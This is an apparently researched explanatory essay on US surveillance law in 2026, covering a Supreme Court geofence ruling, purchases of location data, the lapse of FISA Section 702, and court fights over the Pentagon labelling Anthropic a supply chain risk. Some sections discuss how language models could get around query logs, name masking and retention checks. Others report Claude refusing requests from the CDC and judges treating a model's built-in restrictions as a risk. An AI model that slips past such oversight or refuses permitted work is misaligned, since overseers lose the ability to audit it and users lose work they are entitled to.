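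If the government had obtained the protesters' records from Google under an order, it could no longer argue that one afternoon was too short to matter. Kagan named "a protest march" as an example of a place that Location History has effectively kept under surveillance before the government takes an interest in it.

### What remains of the third-party doctrine

The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching Location History on. Only about a third of Google account holders had done so, which suggested that people could live without it. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government on this point but advised the Court not to rely on how short the period was.

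Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and warned Android users that their devices would not work correctly without it. Google did not explain in the prompt how often it would record users' location or how the government might get the records. More fundamentally, she thought it made no sense to examine each app separately, because almost everything people do on a smartphone, such as sending an email or uploading a photo, requires a choice beyond turning on the phone.

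The government's lawyer, Eric Feigin, had made this argument easier for her. He eventually conceded that police would need a warrant for photos, calendars and email, according to OPB's *Privacy and law enforcement clash as the Supreme Court wrestles with 'geofence'* (2026). People choose to store those with Google too, so it was hard for him to explain why choosing to store their location should be different.

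Kagan concluded that people who use their phones normally do not share private information with a company in a way that allows it to be "freely passed on to the government." Like Roberts in *Carpenter*, she distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* rather than overruling them, reasoning that location records reveal much more than cancelled cheques or dialled numbers and that people do not truly share them.

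Gorsuch asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial". It probably did not, since police can still obtain bank records without a warrant. But the government's argument that apps are optional is now much weaker. Kagan listed weather apps, like the protester's, among the ordinary services that use a phone's location.

### The dissents

Justice Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined much of his argument about privacy, while Justice Clarence Thomas joined only his argument that the Court should not have decided the case.

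Alito's hardest question for the majority was why the Constitution protects phone locations but not bank records. Few people can manage without a payment card, and a year of card payments can reveal a person's psychiatrist, church and political donations. Kagan's distinction is easy to accept for the paper cheques in *Miller* but less persuasive for modern bank records. She did not explain why people share a payment with their bank more willingly than they share their location with Google.

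Alito also thought two hours of tracking too brief to create the all-encompassing record that worried the Court in *Carpenter*. Gorsuch asked why looking at the data invaded Chatrie's privacy when an officer could have followed him for the same two hours. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court had let police use a radio beeper to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. Kagan replied that the beeper was a rudimentary aid to following one car on public roads. Her answer is convincing on the facts of *Chatrie*, because the police asked for the records more than three weeks after the robbery, when it was too late for an officer to follow anyone during those two hours.

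Barrett, who said she did not disagree with *Carpenter*, wrote separately that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in "public movements that he voluntarily disclosed to Google". Under her approach, the protesters would probably lose even if the agency had compelled a company to produce the data, because they were in a public place and had let their apps access their location.

Alito objected on procedural grounds that the ruling would make no difference to Chatrie. A majority of the Fourth Circuit's judges had already thought that the officers acted in good faith, and Google had abandoned the system that made the search possible. Kagan replied that courts may settle a constitutional question first to guide the police. Before the ruling, Laperruque (2026) had warned in *SCOTUS's Signals in Chatrie and on the Potential Limits of Location Tracking* that if courts avoid judging a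 new technique because officers reasonably believed it was lawful, officers can keep relying on that belief.

### What went back to the Fourth Circuit

The Court returned the case to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. That court must also reconsider whether prosecutors may use the evidence under the good-faith exception. Chatrie could therefore win the argument about searches and remain convicted, as Carpenter did.

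Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have gone further and held at least the second and third steps unconstitutional. The warrant directed officers to "attempt" to narrow the list but gave them no criteria for doing so and did not require them to return to the magistrate. The officers first asked for the additional data and account information on all 19 users, and settled for nine only because Google insisted on a shorter list.

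Returning to a judge between steps seems workable. Brookings' *Supreme Court weighs constitutionality of geofence warrants* quotes Feigin telling the Court that the government had done it with more recent warrants. When an agency buys a year of records for a whole city, no judge is involved, and no company like Google is there to object if the agency wants to look at everyone.

### Does the ruling cover purchases?

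None of the justices discussed purchased data or data brokers in their opinions, though Barrett briefly asked at argument about police buying data instead of getting a warrant. Laperruque thought the issue was almost certain to reach the Court eventually if Congress did not deal with it.

The argument that Chatrie covers purchased records starts with Kagan's wording. She wrote that a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy "in records about his cell phone's location", and that police invade it when they "acquire" or "access" those records. An agency that buys the records acquires them, so on this reading the purchase is a search, though how the agency obtained them may affect whether the search was reasonable.

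Her treatment of the third-party doctrine supports the same conclusion. In *Miller*, the depositor lost because he had taken the risk that his bank would pass his information to the government, and selling information is one way to do that. If people no longer take that risk by using their phones in ordinary ways, it is hard to see why a broker's willingness to sell should remove their protection. The same objection applies to the theory, which ODNI's advisers suggested in 2022, that a company can consent to the sale on its own.

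Purchases also raise Kagan's concern about databases more sharply than Chatrie did. The police in that case received two hours of data about nine people, and she was troubled that they could have asked for any other two hours. An agency that has bought the whole database can look at any period without having to ask for it.

Government lawyers can quote other words from the same opinion. When Kagan summarised the holding, she wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" the information, and she described a geofence warrant as "compelling a company" to hand over data. The case did not involve a sale of data, so a lower court could treat *Chatrie* as a decision about compelled disclosure and leave the question of purchases open. But Kagan was not addressing purchases, so the choice between "demand" and "acquire" probably should not settle that question.

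A better argument against extending the ruling to purchases is that brokers' records differ from Location History. Kagan emphasised that people use Location History as a personal journal, which they can consult and edit. The protester cannot open the broker's file, and probably does not know which broker has it. *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, followed Kagan's emphasis by describing the ruling as resolving uncertainty about location records kept in the cloud.

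But *Carpenter* protected cell tower records that customers never see and that phone companies keep for their own business. Kagan treated the journal as an additional reason for protection, not a requirement, so the difference weakens the protesters' case but does not defeat it.

It would matter more to Gorsuch, who thought the data was Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit it, delete it and exclude others from it, and because Google had promised to guard it against unauthorised disclosure. At argument, Unikowsky also cited a privacy policy that he said barred Google from giving the data to advertisers. The companies that supply brokers may have made no such promise. However, Kagan's opinion had a five-justice majority without Gorsuch, so the protesters might not need his vote.

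Another objection is that the data is already available to others. Chief Justice Roberts raised a version of this with Unikowsky, suggesting that people who turn on Location History make the information public to the extent that others can reach it. Roberts later joined Kagan's opinion, but his point is stronger when thousands of companies can buy the data. The protester can answer that she did not put her records up for sale. If brokers could end her expectation of privacy by selling them widely enough, her constitutional rights would depend on the brokers' sales.

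Her answer would be weaker if an app had warned her plainly. Kagan asked Unikowsky whether a flashing red notice that Google could give data to the government would make a difference. He accepted that it might, if the notice said the company was the government's partner and gave it data all the time. Most purchases would still be open to challenge, because Senator Wyden had found no company in the trade that told people about sales to government contractors for national security purposes.

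On the whole, Kagan's wording gives the agency some support, but her reasoning gives the protesters more. A judge could limit *Chatrie* to compelled records without contradicting it, but would then have to explain why police intrude on someone's privacy when they demand two hours of records with a warrant but not when they buy a year of them without one.

Even if buying location records counts as a search, the Defense Intelligence Agency could argue that *Chatrie* does not restrict intelligence work, as it argued about *Carpenter*. Kagan wrote that a warrant is usually required when law enforcement officials look for evidence of a crime, and the Court had no reason to go beyond that in an ordinary robbery case.

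### Browsing records

The holding covers only location data, although much of Kagan's reasoning would apply to other data on a phone. EFF's *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* (2026) interprets the ruling more broadly, as bringing "app data" under the Fourth Amendment.

Browsing records seem to pass both of Kagan's tests. A list of the websites someone has visited can reveal an illness or a political opinion more directly than a list of places, and reading websites is an ordinary use of a phone. Kagan also thought users reasonably regard emails, documents and photographs as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers. A search history saved in a Google account is similar, since its owner can consult and delete it. Gorsuch cited a 2023 Colorado decision holding that police had interfered with a suspect's possessory interest in his search history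 by copying it.

Alito, writing only for himself on this point, thought Google searches, Amazon purchases and Venmo payments still clearly fell under the third-party doctrine. But he predicted that the majority's limits would soon fade and that the warrant requirement might spread to "all forms of digital surveillance".

The records that agencies buy may be harder to protect than a saved search history. Advertising companies assemble browsing logs from visits to many unrelated sites, and the people whose visits are logged cannot open or edit them. The internet metadata that the NSA buys is harder still to protect, because a record that one computer contacted another is much like the dialled numbers in *Smith*. But a website's name usually reveals more than a phone number does, so a court could also compare the metadata to location records. *Chatrie* gives judges a reason to consider that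 comparison but does not settle it.

### Running AI on data bought before the ruling

An agency that bought location data before June 2026 may still have it. If a court rules that such purchases are searches, the earlier purchases would count as searches too, because the court would be interpreting what the Fourth Amendment already required. But the ruling would not automatically require the agency to delete the data. The agency could also argue that its analysts may keep querying data it already owns, including with AI models developed after the purchase.

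Kagan's opinion offers opponents of that argument little direct support. She wrote that the search occurred when the police acquired or gained access to the data. An opponent could say that an analyst gains access to a person's movements by opening a stored file for the first time, but Kagan was writing about getting records out of Google, so this is a rather broad reading of "access".

Gorsuch went further, reasoning that the government had searched Chatrie's data when it compelled Google to look through it, and again when it "later examined that data for itself" and demanded more. In his view, examining data after receiving it can count as a search. But no other justice joined his opinion, and his reasoning works only if the data belongs to the person it describes.

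The justices came closest to the AI question when they discussed the first step of the geofence process. To find 19 phones, Google's software had to check every Location History account. Sotomayor suggested that this could not be a search, because neither the government nor a Google employee had looked at the accounts and only "a mechanical item that sorts" had gone through them. Unikowsky replied that people use software as a tool for finding things, so running it through a private account is still a search.

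Kagan then asked whether every database search would count under his theory. Unikowsky said no, because Google kept each person's history in a separate, password-protected account. He compared the accounts to a row of safe deposit boxes. The Court never ruled on whether the scan was a search of everyone.

Neither side's theory would give most people in the protest example much protection. If Sotomayor's suggestion also applied to software the government runs itself, a model could read the movements of a million residents, and this would count as searching only the people it named. Unikowsky's theory would protect all of them if their data were in individual locked accounts, but a broker's bulk file isn't divided that way. The residents would do better to challenge the government's purchase of the data than its scan of the data.

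Location data can identify people even when their names are removed. Google withheld names until the last step, but the defence's expert identified three of the supposedly anonymous people from their movements and some public records. An AI model can now do the same for a whole crowd, without police needing a company to supply the names. In his rebuttal argument, Unikowsky warned of revolutionary consequences "when ... AI is monitoring everything we do as opposed to a human being", OPB reported.

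### How a purchase could come before a judge

A criminal case would be the most straightforward way to test whether the Fourth Amendment limits government purchases of location data. Suppose the FBI finds a suspect through data it bought, and she asks the judge to exclude the evidence. She would first have to learn that the bureau had used such data. She could then object only to the use of her own location records because, as Justice Barrett reminded Unikowsky, a defendant cannot assert other people's Fourth Amendment rights. If the file also covered a million other people, the purchase might look worse, but that would not strengthen her claim.

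If the judge agreed that the purchase was an unlawful search, prosecutors would argue that the agents had acted in good faith. This would be harder to argue than in *Chatrie*, because the officers there had a warrant from a magistrate and agents who buy data have none. Prosecutors could say that the agents followed their own lawyers' advice, and could cite a 2011 Supreme Court decision, quoted by Alito, under which courts exclude evidence only for "deliberate" and "culpable" violations. That defence is fairly strong for a purchase made in 2025. It is weaker for one made after June 29, 2026, when the agency's lawyers knew that the Court had protected even two hours of location records and had refused to treat the use of an app as consent.

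## The foreign intelligence route and the lapse of Section 702, 2026

An agency could identify the organisers of a protest outside city hall without buying data if it already held their messages. If one organiser emailed a cousin who works for a foreign ministry, the NSA may be able to collect the cousin's email, including the organiser's messages, which can reveal more than location data. That power came from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lapsed on June 12, 2026. Collection has continued under a court approval that lasts until March 2027.

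### From a yearly certification to an American's email

Ordinary surveillance under the act requires a judge to find probable cause about each target. Under Section 702, the FISA court approved a set of rules once a year and left the choice of targets to the agencies. The steps below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) and from ODNI's *2026 ASTR for CY2025* (2026), an annual statistical report on surveillance:

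1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certified what kinds of foreign intelligence they wanted, such as information on terrorism or foreign governments. They also sent the court their procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the results.
2. The court checked the procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and could approve them for up to a year.
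3. Analysts at the NSA or the FBI chose targets, who had to be foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad and likely to have or receive foreign intelligence.
4. The government ordered American communications companies to hand over the messages of those targets.
5. The NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center stored what they received and searched it.

The court sometimes refused approval. In February 2025, it rejected a new certification on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter test that applies to information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April.

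The organiser's email arrives at the fourth step. The cousin is the target, and picking up her message along with his is called incidental collection. Three federal appeals courts and the court that reviews the FISA court's decisions have found this reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a student note in the Texas Law Review. The Ninth Circuit relied partly on the idea behind the third-party doctrine, reasoning that an American who writes to a foreign target has shared the message with someone else.

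Agencies must then limit what they do with her message. They generally delete irrelevant information about Americans and replace names in their reports with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". They may search the stored messages only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and they must record every American's name, number or other identifier they use as a search term. Since 2024, an FBI employee has also had to write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before using such a term, and the Justice Department must audit each of these searches within 180 days.

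Under those rules, an FBI agent could not look up the organiser merely because she had organised a protest. But the bureau has broken its rules on such searches before. The FISA court called its violations "persistent and widespread", and they included searches for people arrested during protests, as Just Security recounted.

### What the official figures count

The number of foreign targets rose by about a fifth in 2025, while the FBI's searches for Americans remained far below their earlier level.

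| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| FBI search terms about US persons | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center search terms about US persons | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA searches about US persons in metadata only | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |

The FBI's reporting years run from December to November. Its count fell by 94 percent in three years, from 119,383 in 2022, and the government attributes the drop largely to tighter controls.

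These figures do not show how many Americans the agencies looked up. One person may have several email addresses and phone numbers, and each counts separately. A term the FBI uses fifty times counts once. The FBI also counts every term in a batch search as American if any one of them is. The figures also do not show how many Americans' messages are in the databases, a number the NSA has refused to estimate.

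The counts may also leave out searches that agencies did not recognise as searches about Americans. The FBI's Advanced Filter Function let users pick a case file or an account from a menu and review the messages of people in contact with foreign targets. The Justice Department decided that picking those people amounted to running new queries, and the FBI switched the tool off, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). Because the FBI had not logged these searches properly, the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) called the true total for 2024 "unknown and likely unknowable".

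On March 17, 2026, the FISA court renewed its approval of the program but objected to other filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and elsewhere. According to a New York Times report relayed by Nextgov/FCW, the court believes that narrowing the results of a search about a foreigner to one American's messages effectively makes it a search about that American. If the report is right, the figures for 2025 are probably too low as well. The Brennan Center described the tools as a continuing, systemic violation of the 2024 rules. In its talking points, the government conceded only that its approach "could present deficiencies". The opinion is still classified, so outsiders cannot tell which description is fairer.

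### How a language model strains the rules

The filter tools matter here because a language model could do similar work on a much larger scale. Anthropic was reportedly willing to let the NSA use Claude on material collected under FISA. Restore the Fourth's *Why bother querying FISA databases when you can prompt instead* objected that this material surely includes the Section 702 database, and therefore Americans' messages.

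A model can also find the organiser without anyone entering her name, which the query rules do not anticipate. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center raised this problem in Just Security in July 2026. She added that a model can write and refine its own search terms or pass them to an AI agent. It is then unclear whose search the log should record.

The Texas Law Review note gives the best reply. In 2023 the FISA court let the NSA use software to label and organise raw messages without treating this as a query, provided the software did not show the messages to anyone or act on them itself. In 2024 the court approved a CIA system that processes data on arrival but returns results only when an analyst submits a query. The note suggests that these classified systems probably resemble a search engine built on a language model.

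Under the court's reasoning, a model runs a query when it gives an analyst a list of organisers, but not when it reads every message to build an index. To run the query, the analyst would need a foreign intelligence purpose and a factual reason, recorded in advance. The paper concludes that current AI systems probably cannot meet that requirement by themselves, which leaves a human responsible for each search.

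This reply works well for the question of who organised the protest, since that question has no foreign intelligence purpose. It works less well if the analyst asks which people in contact with the cousin's ministry are planning demonstrations. That question has a plausible foreign purpose and contains no American's name, yet the answer could be the organiser. The additional protections for Americans, such as the FBI's approval rule, apply to searches that use an American's identifier. The March ruling may help close this gap, because the court reportedly looked at what the filter tools did to the results and not only at what the analyst entered. Under the same approach, a model that singles out Americans' messages would count as searching for Americans.

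Faiza Patel also thought models would weaken two protections that apply after collection:

- **Masking.** An official who wants to know which American a report refers to must ask the agency that wrote it, and the agency logs the request. A model might work out the name from the surrounding details without any request. The experiments on anonymous interviews and forum posts make this plausible, although none of them used intelligence reports.
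- **Retention.** Agencies generally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years unless a senior official finds in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence need. A model could draft such findings by the thousand, and an official who has to sign thousands of them is unlikely to read each one carefully.

These are predictions about what agencies could do, and there is no public evidence that they have used models in either way. Congress has not addressed AI in this program, and any decisions the FISA court has made specifically about language models are secret. Some supporters of Section 702 also want answers: Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, written by former officials, called the program historically indispensable but said Congress should use the renewal deadline to examine how the executive branch uses it.

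### The government's case

Officials say that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, relies on Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also credit the program with stopping an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, but about 75 years of spying on foreign governments makes it believable that reading their officials' email is useful.

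ODNI defends searches for information about Americans by stressing that they collect nothing new and can protect the person concerned. An analyst might discover that hackers are targeting an American company, or that a traveller who shares a terrorist's name is somebody else and no longer needs to be investigated. Intelligence officials add that a warrant requirement would slow urgent work and prevent analysts from following hunches.

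The figures support part of this argument. The FBI estimated that in 2025 it used 786 search terms mainly to protect the American concerned. It could hardly get an ordinary warrant against the victim of a cyberattack, who has done nothing wrong. But it used 3,934 terms, about half the total, for Americans who were targets or subjects of its own investigations. Warrants are normally meant to protect people in that position, and the bureau may already have had enough evidence to get one in some of these cases.

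The government also points to the FBI's improved compliance, which ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) puts at 98.9 percent for the searches that the Justice Department reviewed. That is better than in the years when the FBI ran searches on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, but it is less reassuring if the filter tools kept other searches out of the audits. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, a senator complained that the FBI ran more than three times as many "sensitive" queries in 2025 as in 2024. The overall fall in searches since 2022 therefore does not show that politically sensitive ones have become rarer.

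### How Congress let the authority lapse

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. The Trump administration wanted to extend it for 18 months without changes. Lawmakers from both parties, including some Trump supporters, wanted to require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. In mid-April, House Republican leaders postponed a vote because their own members were rebelling.

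A brief stopgap extended the law past its deadline. The Senate then rejected a three-year renewal, and on April 30 Congress passed a 45-day extension to June 12. Senator Wyden said he had used the opportunity to secure a promise about the March ruling. His office's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* reproduces a letter in which the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, urged the administration to declassify the ruling and publish it within 15 days. The advocacy group Demand Progress noted that the 15 days passed without publication.

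In early June, President Trump named Bill Pulte, a federal mortgage official, as acting director of national intelligence. The law that created the job calls for "extensive national security expertise", as a Techdirt article pointed out. The director also helps certify what Section 702 may collect. Democratic support for renewal collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

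Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt after the lapse, instead blamed Trump for tying renewal to a voting bill that could not pass. Just Security cited the quarrel over the intelligence post and the older disagreement about reform. All of these probably contributed. Some Republicans insisted on a warrant rule, so a renewal without one needed Democratic votes, and the Pulte appointment made those votes much harder to get.

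### Why collection did not stop

Section 702 was automatically repealed after June 12, along with the rest of the part of the act that contained it. But Congress had included a transition rule that keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in force until its own expiry date. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) reports, citing three people, that the court had approved the program until March 2027. The Brennan Center calculates the last day as March 17.

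Companies might still question whether they have to obey an order issued under a repealed law, and in 2024 two providers privately warned that they would stop complying if the law expired. The Congressional Research Service thinks the transition rule answers most of their concerns, because it preserves both the orders and the companies' protection from lawsuits. The FISA court can still compel a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. In 2008, the court ruled that wording similar to the transition rule's kept orders in effect after an earlier surveillance law had expired.

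Once the approval runs out, the government will generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target whose messages it wants to collect inside the United States. In 2025, it had an estimated 606 targets under the parts of the act that require individual orders, compared with nearly 350,000 under Section 702. The government would presumably have to drop most of the foreign targets or watch them by other means.

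Those other means could be worse for Americans' privacy. On June 6, Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. Executive Order 12333 already allows surveillance abroad without court approval, including bulk collection that names no target. Under one such program, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Faiza Patel explained that the FBI has no specific rules for searching data collected under 12333 for Americans, beyond a general duty to have a "valid purpose". An analyst who asked a model the question about demonstrations would face fewer obstacles searching that data than searching the Section 702 database.

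The repeal also removed Section 704, which required a court order before the government targeted an American abroad in circumstances where police would need a warrant in the United States. Executive Order 12333 still requires the attorney general to find probable cause in such cases, but it doesn't require a judge's approval.

### The attempt to renew it before January

In the November elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress, which gave supporters of renewing Section 702 unchanged a reason to hurry. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Politico that he wanted to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported the plan on November 18.

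Some senior Democrats also want to act before January. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, said that waiting would produce "a very different 702". Warner, his counterpart in the Senate, also supports renewal in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress in November that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. Their warning is harder to accept because collection did not stop in June, but it becomes more pressing as March approaches.

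Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to getting them. On November 12, EFF and more than 25 other groups objected to adding Section 702 to the defence bill during final negotiations between the two chambers. They called this "a serious procedural and substantive failure" because members would have too little opportunity to debate it. They want Congress to require a warrant for searches about Americans and close the data broker loophole. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) had argued in August that the lapse gave Congress a chance to fix the law without the pressure of a deadline.

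Members are also debating the program without the March ruling that found fault with it. A 2024 law gives the government 180 days to review significant FISA court opinions for release, so the deadline for that ruling would have been in mid-September. On October 29, Laperruque (2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to conceal its misconduct, in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

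As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and Congress had not restored the authority when *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* appeared on December 4. If the lame-duck session ends without a renewal, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the court's approval expires.

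## Court rulings, presidential orders and bills, June to December 2026

While Congress argued over Section 702, two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and reached opposite results. President Trump replaced his predecessor's rules on national security AI. Congress still passed no law restricting purchases of Americans' data, so the agency in the protest example could buy the records in December 2026 under much the same statutes as in January, but its AI supplier had less power to object.

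### Two designations under two laws

Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes on March 3, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts. Anthropic challenged one in a federal trial court in San Francisco. The other rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The two laws define a supply chain risk similarly but not identically.

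| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Result | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation upheld 2 to 1, September 25 |

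### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on three grounds. The law firm Jones Walker noted that each would have been enough by itself.

The first was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin found most of the evidence of motive in the government's statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael had complained that Anthropic was becoming increasingly hostile in the press, in a four-page memorandum that was the only analysis behind the designation.

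Government lawyers replied that the department would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term without saying so publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, signing the contract would not have spared Anthropic from the department's action.

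Her second ground was due process. The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling the company what it was accused of. Lin thought a hearing would have been useful, because Michael's memorandum rested on a mistaken fear that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

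Finally, Lin held that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under section 3252 and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. The section lets him keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems, but it does not let him forbid every military contractor to do any business with that supplier, as his post on X had done.

Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to switch AI vendors by lawful means, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

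Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That concern is fair and would justify buying from another supplier, but it does not explain why the government needed to stop the housing finance regulator from using Claude.

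### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He relied on three facts: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas military operation. Katsas thought these facts left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

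Anthropic argued that the 2018 act was aimed at hostile governments and other bad actors, so a company was a risk only if it meant harm. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" as arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" as declining to grant something. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, wrote in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority cared about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

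Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who subvert technology by deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a certain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable.

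The majority's one good textual point is that the 2018 act refers to "any person" where the older law refers to an "adversary". Henderson is more persuasive on the verbs, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts usually read a general word in light of the words around it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for preferring a dictionary to Congress's account of the threats it had in mind.

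The different statutes cannot explain why Katsas and Lin disagreed over the Constitution. Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim because he thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had concluded from largely the same events that the public criticism provoked the punishment. On due process, Katsas thought it was enough that the department notified Anthropic promptly after the decision and then let it respond. The 2018 act allows an agency to delay notice for urgent national security reasons.

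The judges also weighed the practical evidence differently. Lin had examined an incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. She had also considered an Anthropic executive's question about a military operation, noting that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection. Katsas deferred more to the department's view of such events. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

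On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

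### What a supplier can still refuse

Neither Lin's ruling nor the D.C. Circuit's decided whether AI surveillance of Americans is lawful. The cases concerned how the government may treat a company that refuses to assist with such surveillance, so the judges did not need to decide whether an analyst may search a purchased file for protesters.

The rulings affect how much protection a contract can offer. A supplier has always been able to refuse a term and lose the sale. Under Lin's ruling, the government may not also punish the supplier for complaining in public. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, however, the refusal itself can justify excluding the company from all the department's contracts and from work as a subcontractor, provided the secretary finds that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A company that sells to many defence contractors could therefore lose far more than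 one government sale.

Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation and described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company. That may be true of Anthropic, which is very large, but a smaller supplier might not survive long enough to get a ruling.

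The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to limits built into a model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. If an analyst asked Claude to name everyone who attended a protest outside city hall and Claude declined, then on the majority's reading it would have "denied" the department a function, even though Anthropic meant no harm and the request might have broken the Privacy Act.

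OpenAI may be somewhat safer, because the department agreed to the company's clause on purchased data and to software that blocks forbidden requests. Officials would find it awkward to call a restriction they had signed a threat to national security. But Anthropic's restrictions were also in its contract when the department objected to them, and a future secretary could decide that OpenAI's are unreasonable too.

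### Memorandum 11

President Trump had already weakened suppliers' position in another way on June 5, when he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It bars companies from disabling models that the government has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). The rule makes little difference to Anthropic, which cannot switch off a model installed on the department's systems. It matters more to OpenAI, which runs its models in the cloud and has said that it could end its contract if the government broke the terms. OpenAI could still argue that its filters are permissible, because blocking a single request may not count as disabling a model.

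The memorandum's main purpose is to make national security agencies adopt AI faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* called it the national security complement to Trump's wider AI agenda, which includes removing Biden-era oversight requirements.

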